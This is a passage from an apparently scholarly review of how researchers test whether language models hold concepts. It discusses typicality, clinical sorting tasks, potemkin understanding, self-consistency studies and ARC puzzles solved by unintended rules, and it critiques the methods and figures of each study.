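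To compare the models' categories with people's, Shani and colleagues used a program to sort the items by their embeddings into as many groups as people use. They measured agreement between the two sets of groups with *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 with their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best internal layer, so their groupings broadly followed the human categories but were far from identical.

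The researchers then measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's ratings. Most models had a rank correlation below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The highest correlation highlighted in the paper was 0.38, from an older model called BERT.

An example with four birds shows how both results can hold. Suppose people order them from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, owl, penguin, while a model's embeddings place owl closest to "bird", then robin, penguin and sparrow. If all four are much closer to each other than to any chair or table, the program will separate birds from furniture perfectly. The rank correlation for typicality will still be zero, because it depends only on the order within the category.

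The study's results also suggest how a model could get the broad categories without much understanding. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much simpler programs that build embeddings based on which words occur near each other, scored about as well on AMI as modern language models did at their best. Nearby words can help separate birds from furniture because texts about robins and penguins both mention eggs and nests, while texts about chairs rarely do. A good match with human categories is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond this sort of statistical learning.

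But the low typicality scores are also weak evidence that the models lack the concepts. As the ratings of odd numbers showed, typicality is separate from membership, so a model could identify exactly what belongs to a category and still rank its members unusually. The similarity between two embeddings is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. Du and colleagues measured similarity in two open models, using both the models' choices and their internal features. For Qwen2-VL, the similarities inferred from its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but those calculated from its features correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1 the difference was small, 0.51 against 0.49. Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their method needs access to the embeddings. A model might well give human-like typicality ratings if asked for them directly.

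Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion as well, that language models compress information aggressively while people keep richer categories. They score each grouping by adding two quantities:

- *Complexity* is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, this is 0 bits with a single group, 1 bit with two groups of four, and 3 bits if every item has its own group.
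- *Distortion* is the average squared distance between each item's embedding and the centre of its group.

A lower total means a more efficient grouping, and the models' groupings always had lower totals than the human categories. However, the program that made the models' groupings works by reducing the distances that distortion measures. People did not form their categories to be compact in a model's embeddings, so it would be surprising if the human categories had scored better. The claim about compression depends on this comparison, though the typicality result does not.

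### Tests devised for patients and children

Russian clinicians diagnose disorders of thinking with a task called "the fourth is odd", which is closely related to the odd-one-out task. In 2023, Chuganskaya, Kovalev and Panov, in *The Problem of Concept Learning and Goals of Reasoning*, proposed using such clinical tests to examine whether language models think in concepts "in the psychological sense". They sorted the models' wrong answers into types of distorted conceptual thinking taken from the tradition that Vygotsky founded. They reported that the mistakes fell into several of these types, and that the tests could be useful for training models as well as evaluating them.

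Studying mistakes was sensible, because two models with the same score can fail in different ways. But the error types were meant to describe patients, and a label that fits a model's answer doesn't show that the answer had the same cause. If a patient puts a hammer with a log, a clinician may suspect that he is thinking of a situation in which people use both. A model could make the same choice because the two words often occur together. The labels are not straightforward even with patients. *Diagnosis of Thought Disorders Using the Methodology of Objects Classification* (Andreeva, 2026) reviews the problems of interpreting these tests. Studying mistakes also can't detect a pseudoconcept, because a pseudoconcept gives right answers.

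For *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) turned 19 classic tasks from research on children into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 wrote 11 questions for each task, and Dhole checked them by hand. The questions were then given to two small language models, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, from text that included speech to children. Each model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability.

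On class inclusion, the task about black cows and sleeping cows, the smaller model got four of the 11 questions right and the larger model got three. Eleven questions are too few to distinguish a model that consistently misreads them, as many children seem to, from one that guesses. If each question had only two options, a guesser would get three or fewer right about 11% of the time. On a task about working out causes, the smaller model got nine right and the larger only two, which suggests that the results depend heavily on details of the questions or the models. Both got seven right on questions modelled on Gelman and Markman's blackbird and flamingo.

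Small models are trained on relatively little text, which is an advantage because that text is less likely to include descriptions of the experiments. But small models are also more likely than large ones to fail because they can't handle the format of a question, as Hu and Frank found in tests of grammar.

In another kind of test, the rule changes without notice. In the best known, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number and hears only whether each match was right. The rule changes after ten right answers in a row. Psychologists call matches that still follow the old rule *perseverative* errors. In *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, Zhong, Song and Li (2026) reviewed 101 papers in which researchers gave language models classic psychological tasks. One of the five areas they covered was problem-solving and executive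 control, to which card sorting belongs.

In both card sorting and the correction test, an unexpected "wrong" should lead the sorter to give up a rule, but only the correction test requires deciding whether the old group still belongs together. A wrong name in the block game shows that the child's grouping was mistaken all along, while a changed rule in card sorting leaves every earlier match correct. A model could also do well on a text version of card sorting by matching the word "red" on one card to "red" on another and trying a different feature whenever it is told "wrong". A good score would show that it can switch between rules, but not that it has a concept of any of the features.

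### Whether language models do "primitive thinking"

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, uses Vygotsky's ideas to explain how language models produce sensible answers. "ZPD" stands for *zone of proximal development*, Vygotsky's term for what a child can do with help but not yet alone. Wallis disputes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that a system must understand text to predict the next word really well. Wallis thinks a model continues familiar patterns of activity, which he calls practices, without using words to refer to things. He calls this primitive thinking and suggests that animals and infants also think this way.

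One of Wallis's examples is an illiterate peasant whom researchers showed a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log. They wanted him to pick out the three tools, but he insisted that the log belonged with the others. When they pointed out that the other three were tools, he answered, "Yes, but even if we have tools, we still need wood". Wallis takes this to show that the peasant organised the world by the work to be done.

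Language models mostly seem to group objects by category, rather than putting the log with the saw as the peasant did. The dimensions that Du and colleagues recovered from GPT-3.5's choices placed 83% of objects in the right category, and several of these dimensions were narrower than people's. People more often went by how things looked. So the models' groupings resemble a schooled adult's much more than the peasant's.

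Wallis could reply that answering quizzes is also a practice, and that a model could be continuing the pattern of the many examples in texts of people sorting things into categories. This may be true, but a theory that explains both answers equally well gets no support from either. To gain support, it would have to predict that a system that only continues familiar practices would fail at some task, such as sorting by a new rule that no text describes.

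Wallis's other main example is chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, can play quite well from a list of moves such as "Nf3". The moves don't identify a knight as the same piece from one turn to the next, so Wallis suggests that the model is completing the performance of a game without reasoning about pieces. But a human player can work out where the knight is from the same symbols, so the form of the input doesn't settle what a model or a person computes from it. Wallis reports no experiment on a language model. He describes a simulated robot that finds its way through a maze by repeating remembered sequences of behaviour, which shows that this method can produce sensible behaviour but not that language models use it.

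The peasant's reply is also poor evidence that he lacked the concept of a tool, because he accepted the category and then explained why he preferred his own grouping. Like the children who paired a cow with milk, he may have understood the task differently from the person who set it.

### Tests the models have read about

Dhole notes that books and websites discuss several of the classic tests at length, including the Sally-Anne test. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A model trained on many accounts of this test can answer "in the basket" without working out what Sally believes. Researchers call the presence of a test or its answers in a model's training data *contamination*.

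Contamination may have affected *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), which repeated an experiment on what makes something a mop, a pencil or a whistle. GPT-4 matched people's judgments very well, but GPT-3 did not. GPT-4 may have understood the words better, or it may have benefited from training on text about the questions, which were taken from the original experiment. New questions of the same kind would help to separate these explanations. Contamination is less likely to have inflated the scores in Shani and colleagues' study, because the old typicality ratings were not machine-readable until the team digitised them, and the models did badly on typicality anyway.

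*Thinking and Speech Chapter 5* explains that the invented words in Vygotsky's block-sorting task were supposed to be new to everyone. Books and papers now give their meanings, so a language model may have been trained on the solution, which would be a serious problem for the test.

Another problem is that describing the blocks in words removes much of what makes the task hard. The description "a red cylinder, tall and narrow" already picks out height and width and makes them as prominent as colour and shape. Photographs would restore the difficulty, but a model might then fail because it perceives images poorly. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing the lengths of lines. An experimenter would therefore first have to check that the model can tell which of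 two blocks is taller.

### A correction test for a language model

No published study appears to have given a language model the Vygotsky blocks task. In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis placed GPT-4o in an imaginary block-building scene, but they were studying how it talked to itself. Research on whether models can learn rules from examples is closer to the task, such as the Brown University study described in The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*. If models do rival humans at learning rules, they may be able to solve the blocks task, but a correct solution would not show how they had formed their earlier groups.

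A correction test could use 24 imaginary seeds instead of blocks. Each seed would have a colour, a shape, a weight in milligrams and a number of days to sprout. It would also have one of four new names, such as "tovik" or "brell", based on whether it weighs more than 40 milligrams and whether it sprouts within ten days. If the descriptions gave exact figures, such as 37 milligrams rather than "light", the model would have to find the cutoffs itself.

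The experimenter tells the model that one green seed is a "tovik" and asks it to pick out the others. Suppose it picks all the green seeds. The experimenter then gives the name of one of them, which turns out to be a "brell". A model that was following a rule about colour should give up the whole group, like Ana with her triangles, while one that matched each seed to the sample should remove only that seed, like Ben. But a model might also give up the group simply because the user seems to be objecting. Two further conditions, in separate sessions, would help to detect this:

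| What the experimenter does | Sorter with a rule | Sorter who matches each seed to the sample | Sorter who gives in to any objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals that one chosen seed has another name | Gives up the group | Removes that seed | Gives up the group |
| Reveals that one chosen seed is a "tovik" | Keeps the group | Keeps the group | Keeps the group |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and reveals nothing | Keeps the group | Keeps the group | Gives up the group |

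The experimenter would have to tell the model that the names follow a strict rule, since otherwise the model could reasonably treat the "brell" as an exception. Once the model had found the rule, the experimenter could describe new seeds that look like the known "toviks" but have the weight and sprouting time of a "brell". The seeds must be new because the model can copy the names of the old ones from earlier in the conversation, much as the five-year-old in Johannesburg could have matched the words on his blocks.

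A child is new to the blocks only in the first session, but an experimenter can restart a model and repeat the session hundreds of times with different names, features and dividing lines. The repeated sessions show whether the model gives up the whole group consistently or only occasionally.

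## Language models that define a concept and then misapply it

At the end of the seed game, an experimenter could ask the model what "tovik" means. If it gave the right limits for weight and sprouting time, most people would conclude that it had the concept. Vygotsky distrusted definitions as evidence of a concept because a child may only be repeating what an adult said, and a language model's training text contains far more definitions than any child has heard. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how often models define an ordinary concept correctly and then misapply it.

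One of their examples is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly. According to PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks*, it was then asked to complete a poem in this pattern and offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When the researchers asked the model about its verse, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

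Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin* for a model's failure to apply a concept when its other answers would show understanding if a person gave them. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, whose facades had nothing behind them. A model can also show the opposite mismatch, by adding two numbers correctly and then describing a method it didn't use.

### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

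An exam covers only a tiny share of the questions an examiner could ask about a concept, yet people trust exams. Mancoridis and colleagues explain this by the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. The formal version of the argument has five steps:

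1. X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples.
2. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. It contains f* and a fairly small number of misunderstandings.
4. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts that exposes every human misunderstanding. If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
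5. F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have. If F_l = F_h, the keystone set works for models too. But if F_l contains an f that matches f* on all of S and differs from it elsewhere, a model with that interpretation passes the exam without understanding the concept. Each text it gets wrong is a potemkin.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only three ways, and an examiner asks whether each of these poems is a haiku:

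| | Nature poem, 5-8-5 | Motorbike poem, 5-7-5 | Nature poem, 5-7-5, that mentions Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who accepts only nature poems in 5-7-5 | No | No | Yes |
| Model that is right except about poems that mention Tuesday | No | Yes | No |

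The first two poems form a keystone set because each of the three confused people gets at least one of them wrong. Neither poem would be enough alone. The model gets both right but then rejects a valid haiku.

No person would pick up a rule about Tuesday, so examiners can ignore that possibility when they test people, just as they can ignore quus when they test children. Nobody has a comparable list of the mistakes a language model is likely to make. But like Block's example of the machine, this argument shows only that right answers don't guarantee understanding. The strength of a good exam result as evidence depends on how common mistakes like the one about Tuesday are.

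Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of questions from AP exams, which American high school students take, should score about 95% on another such sample. They doubt that the score predicts how well the model will do the other things people want it to do with the concepts tested.

The formal argument, however, doesn't allow for slips. An interpretation gives every text a fixed answer, so one mistake anywhere in X makes a model's interpretation incorrect. By this standard, the careless sorter who has the concept but gets ten items in 100 wrong doesn't understand it, and neither does anyone who ever miscounts a syllable.

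### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The researchers chose 32 concepts from three areas. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the Shakespearean sonnet. Nine came from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One was Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse. The other 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which leads people to continue something because of what they have already spent on it.

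Seven models each defined every concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. A definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to give the full rhyme scheme and say that the poem is in iambic pentameter. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right, or 211 of the 224. They also did three kinds of task with the concepts:

- *Classifying* meant judging whether something was an instance of the concept. Each literary and game theory concept had ten examples, five of them genuine. Some were poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, which makes contamination less likely. For the biases, psychologists judged whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases. Three of them, drawn from a larger group, judged each case, and the majority view became the answer key.
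- *Generating* meant producing an example under extra constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- *Editing* meant changing an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is how often a model failed these tasks on concepts it had defined correctly. The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers, so the table gives both.

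| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
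| All seven | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates because a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be wrong half the time. After doubling, 0 means perfect answers and 1 means answers no better than guessing. This correction is reasonable. On a test with equal numbers of genuine and false examples, the published rate is one minus the chance-corrected agreement (kappa), so the invented sorter with 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.80 would have a rate of 0.20.

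But the doubling makes the results easy to misread. The paper also describes the rate as the percentage of wrong answers, so a reader could take the average of 0.55 for classifying to mean that the models got 55% of the classifications wrong, when they got 28% wrong. The published averages also make classifying look harder than generating, which averages 0.40, although the models got 40% of the generations wrong. Only the classification column needs halving, because the figures for generating and editing are plain failure rates.

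Averages for the three areas, again as shares of wrong answers, show that the failures were not all of one kind:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at classifying examples of psychological biases, where the answer key is least secure. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, the belief that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Experts could reasonably disagree about this, and the paper gives no figure for how often they did. A model that disagrees with the majority about such a post may still understand the bias.

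The very high failure rate for generating games probably has more to do with the constraints. One task asked for a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with certain probabilities and neither can gain by changing only her own. The prompt also fixed one player's probabilities. Suppose that Player 1 has to take her first action with a probability of 0.3. The model then has to find payoffs that give Player 2 the same average from both of her actions. It could have one action pay her 8 or 2, depending on what Player 1 does, and the other pay 1 or 5:

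0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8

Player 1's payoffs have to balance in a similar way. A student could understand the concept well and still not find numbers that work. The figures are also rough, because each model made only one attempt per concept. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time, while Claude-3.5 failed two times out of nine.

The results are also limited as evidence about ordinary exams, because they use definitions as the keystone and AP exams mostly don't ask students to recite definitions. A model that can define Pareto optimality but can't recognise it would lose marks on a good game theory exam, so its failure to recognise the concept is no reason to distrust the exam.

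### Whether people would do better

A definition is a keystone only if every person who can give it can also use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people meet this condition, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If people do this with the 32 concepts, then a correct definition is not a keystone by the paper's own standard, and a model that defines a concept and misapplies it may be making a mistake that people also make.

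The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They ran a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it defined the concept and also classified some examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten further questions. Requiring more correct classifications at the start improved the results only modestly. This is evidence that the problem goes beyond recited definitions, but ten correct answers is a strict standard. A model that was right 90% of the time, with random mistakes, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

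*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* also considers whether the tasks were too hard, and answers with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Its lay summary goes further and says that anyone with a true understanding would handle such tasks easily. The researchers did not test any people, though. They could have asked students to define the concepts, then given the same tasks to those who succeeded. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much of the 40% failure rate on the generation tasks is peculiar to models.

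The paper's individual examples are good evidence that potemkins exist. It is hard to imagine a fluent English speaker who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but believes that "soft" rhymes with "out". The evidence that potemkins are as common as the paper's figures suggest is much weaker.

Some failures could also be slips in carrying out the task. A language model processes text in chunks called *tokens*, which are often whole words, so its input doesn't directly show how many syllables a word has. A model could know what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables in one it writes. This can't account for every failure, because only four of the 12 literary concepts depend on metre or rhyme, and the models also failed with games and biases. As with the shuffled alphabets, the best check is to test the extra skill by itself. A model that can list words that rhyme with "out" but still offers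 "soft" as a rhyme in a poem doesn't lack knowledge of rhymes.

GPT-4o's apparent recognition of its bad rhyme can count for or against its having the concept of rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's grasp of rhyme is incoherent. But people also miss bad rhymes while writing and notice them on rereading, and nobody concludes that they have two conflicting ideas of rhyme.

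### Models that judge their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might be consistently applying a slightly wrong idea of it, or it might have no stable idea of it. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they asked the model whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept. The *incoherence score* is how often the model's answer didn't match the kind of example it had been asked for, again doubled so that 1 means no better than guessing.

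The other procedure is more general and doesn't require people to grade new answers. It starts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. When a model got a question right, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers.

In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer incorrect when grading it.

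Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such disagreements give a lower bound on how often a model fails to understand. Each disagreement involves at least one mistake, because either the model answered incorrectly or the grader misapplied the concept by rejecting a correct answer, as it did with the cousins. The true number of mistakes could be higher, because this count misses wrong answers that the grader accepts.

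| Model | Verdicts that didn't match the model's own example | Grades that differed from the expected one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 10% | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| GPT-o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7% | 41% |
| All nine | 11% | 31% |

These are plain percentages, and the published averages are twice as large, at 0.22 and 0.62.

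The paper's conclusion that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept is true of GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, whose verdicts on their own game theory examples were close to guessing, but the other seven models were fairly consistent. Without GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, the average share of mismatches falls from 11% to less than 6%, which is weak evidence of deep incoherence across all models. A low share of mismatches doesn't show understanding either. A model that consistently used a 5-8-5 syllable pattern for haikus would write bad haikus, approve all of them, and have no mismatches.

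The lower bound has a different weakness, which is that a model can score badly through lenient grading even if it understands the subject well. A model could avoid disagreement by approving everything it wrote, so the researchers also had each model put a subtle error into its answer and then grade the altered version, which it should reject. This was sensible, but a model that approves everything is then wrong about half the time and gets a published rate of 1. Llama-3.3, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL had rates between 0.82 and 0.86, which could reflect a poor grasp of the concepts or just lenient grading, because the overall rate does not separate wrongly rejected answers from missed errors.

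A model can also fail to introduce a real error, leaving the altered answer correct. A grader that approves this answer is right, but the procedure counts the approval as a mistake. The rate is therefore better described as a lower bound on the mistakes a model makes in writing, altering and grading answers than as a lower bound on misunderstanding.

This may help explain why, in the table, GPT-o3-mini was almost always consistent about its own examples but had a higher rate than GPT-4o in the grading test. Perhaps a more capable model makes subtler errors, which are harder to find afterwards, although the paper doesn't test this.

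### Whether newer models still do it

Models that can define a concept probably misapply it less often than they did in 2025. But nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original tasks on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The closest later study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, mostly newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their own earlier output on 491 concepts.

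Two of their tests closely resemble the earlier incoherence test. The model produces either a valid or an invalid example of a concept and then judges it. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement, so subtracting the score from 1 makes it comparable to the earlier incoherence score. The ten models averaged 0.89 on valid examples and 0.67 on invalid ones. The mean, 0.78, corresponds to an incoherence score of 0.22, the same as the 2025 average.

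However, the equal averages hide a large difference between the models that did worst in 2025 and their successors:

| Model | Valid examples | Invalid examples | Equivalent incoherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | | | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Claude-3.5 (2025 study) | | | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

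The newer models were much more consistent than GPT-4o and Claude-3.5. But progress was not steady, and GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 0.03 and 0.04 in 2025. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Newer models still did badly on some other tests. In one, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the question it had just written. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, neither far above chance. It isn't clear whether the models changed the questions incorrectly or tended to avoid "none of the above".

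Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' consistency with mistakes on medical cases that physicians had checked. The more consistent models were more likely to repeat the mistakes. The finding covers only one field, but it confirms that consistency is a poor measure of correctness.

A model's grading of definitions may be misleading too. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed an essential phrase from a definition. The original described a standby part that takes over when the primary part fails, while the altered version said only that it takes over when a failure occurs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted the altered version. GPT-5.2 restored the missing part when it restated the definition in its reasoning, so it evidently had the correct definition. An attentive person might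 do the same when reading quickly. The result counts against using models to grade definitions, but it hardly shows that GPT-5.2 lacked the concept.

Research on harder problems suggests that misunderstandings become less common as models improve. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers to physics problems by cause. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. Stronger models rarely did, but they still miscalculated, answered a different question, or gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem required. Giving the textbook result is more worrying than a slip in calculation, because a system that relied on surface cues would make the same mistake.

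*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a more direct test of this. The researchers took calculation problems and wrote "trap" versions in which the usual method no longer works. They also predicted the wrong answer that the usual method would give. These traps are dissociating items, and if a model gives the predicted number, that shows how it went wrong. On traps based on problems that a model had solved, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 3% across nine combinations of models and settings, and weaker models failed more often. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations gave exactly the predicted wrong answer.

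Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, reduced these failures in every model but did not eliminate them. On the 2025 benchmark, however, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, made fewer mistakes than DeepSeek-V3 when classifying, about as many when generating, and considerably more when editing.

On the environmental problems, models also made a mistake very similar to the original potemkins. A model can correctly describe a quantity in its notes as the average over a layer, then use it in the calculation as if it were the flow through the surface.

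## Correct grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

Each grid puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, whereas a model's training text may contain many definitions of a haiku. The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. The solver has to make the same change to a new grid.

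Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote 160 simpler puzzles of the same type, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". In one puzzle, each grid contains several coloured shapes, and the solution removes the top and bottom ones. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

A solver can get a single puzzle right without having the concept it tests, which is a reason to group puzzles by concept. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) tested a program that had come second in an ARC competition. The program had solved a puzzle about the topmost stripe in a grid and another about moving objects to a boundary. On new puzzles they wrote about the same two concepts, it solved only 29% of those about top and bottom and 8% of those about boundaries.

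The puzzles within a group vary a lot. In the "same and different" group, one puzzle requires keeping only the shapes that match, another requires keeping the lines that run in the same direction, and a third depends on whether the two halves of a grid are identical. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few of their puzzles have shortcuts, such as copying the test grid unchanged, but they thought it very unlikely that shortcuts would work for most of a group. This assumption is reasonable for a program that relies on a fixed set of tricks, but a solver that can invent a new shortcut for each puzzle could solve a whole group without having the concept.

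In 2023, unintended rules were hardly a concern because GPT-4 solved so few of the puzzles. With three guesses per test grid, people averaged 91% across the 16 concepts and GPT-4 averaged 19%. Two years later, some models were as accurate as people, so it mattered much more which rules they used.

### Grading the rule as well as the grid

Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* that benchmarks like ARC usually supply the right grids but not the rules behind them, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models to state their rule along with each grid. They gave all 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's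 Claude Sonnet 4. The grids came in a text version, with a digit from 0 to 9 for the colour of each cell, and an image version.

For comparison, the researchers used unpublished answers from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures and drew their grids with an editing tool. People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt.

The graders called a rule *correct-intended* if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, *correct-unintended* if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and *incorrect* if it didn't fit the examples. One person graded each rule and another checked it. When four graders independently judged the same 192 rules, their kappa averaged 0.70, which is good agreement but leaves some doubt about individual rules.

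The table gives the results for models that could also write and run Python code.

| | Right grid | Intended rule, with a right or wrong grid | Share of right grids that came with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 19% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21% |
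| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39% |
| People, images | 73% | | 7% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's grasp of the concepts when the puzzles are text and underestimate it when they are images. The image results support this for all three models. The text results support it for o3 and Gemini, whose accuracy was 18 and 14 percentage points higher than their shares of intended rules, but not for Claude. With text, Claude produced a right grid with an unintended or incorrect rule on about 10% of the test grids, and a wrong grid with the intended rule on about 13%. Because these mismatches roughly cancelled out, its accuracy was close to its share of intended rules.

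### A rule about colour codes

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip of cells. Claude, working from text, gave a different rule: take the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This fitted all the examples and produced the right answer. Some invented strips show how that can happen:

| Strip | In digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
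|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, cyan | 2 3 8 | 3 (green) | 3 (green) |
| Blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 (yellow) | 4 (yellow) |
| Orange, magenta, blue | 7 6 1 | 6 (magenta) | 6 (magenta) |
| Green, cyan, red | 3 8 2 | 8 (cyan) | 3 (green) |

If the first two strips are the examples and the third is the test, both rules lead to magenta. The fourth strip is a dissociating item, meaning that the two rules give different answers for it. A person looking at coloured cells would not think of green as smaller than cyan, so the designers had no reason to include a strip like the fourth. The digits were meant only as an arbitrary code, but they gave the models an order that the colours don't have.

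Sometimes an unintended rule led to a wrong answer on the test grid. On the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, Gemini proposed removing the two smallest shapes and using the colour codes to break ties, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. Across all the text puzzles, o3 stated about 137 unintended rules. More than half of them (76) came with a correct grid, so checking a single test grid was not enough to detect them.

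Beger and colleagues tested whether models depend on the digits that stand for colours in ARC puzzles by replacing them with symbols such as "&" and "@". They did this for the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and for a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its scores fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models too reliant on the usual digits. But symbol grids may also be harder for a model to read, a problem that also made the results with shuffled alphabets ambiguous. Changing which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar format and still break many of the accidental patterns.

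### Right rules with wrong grids

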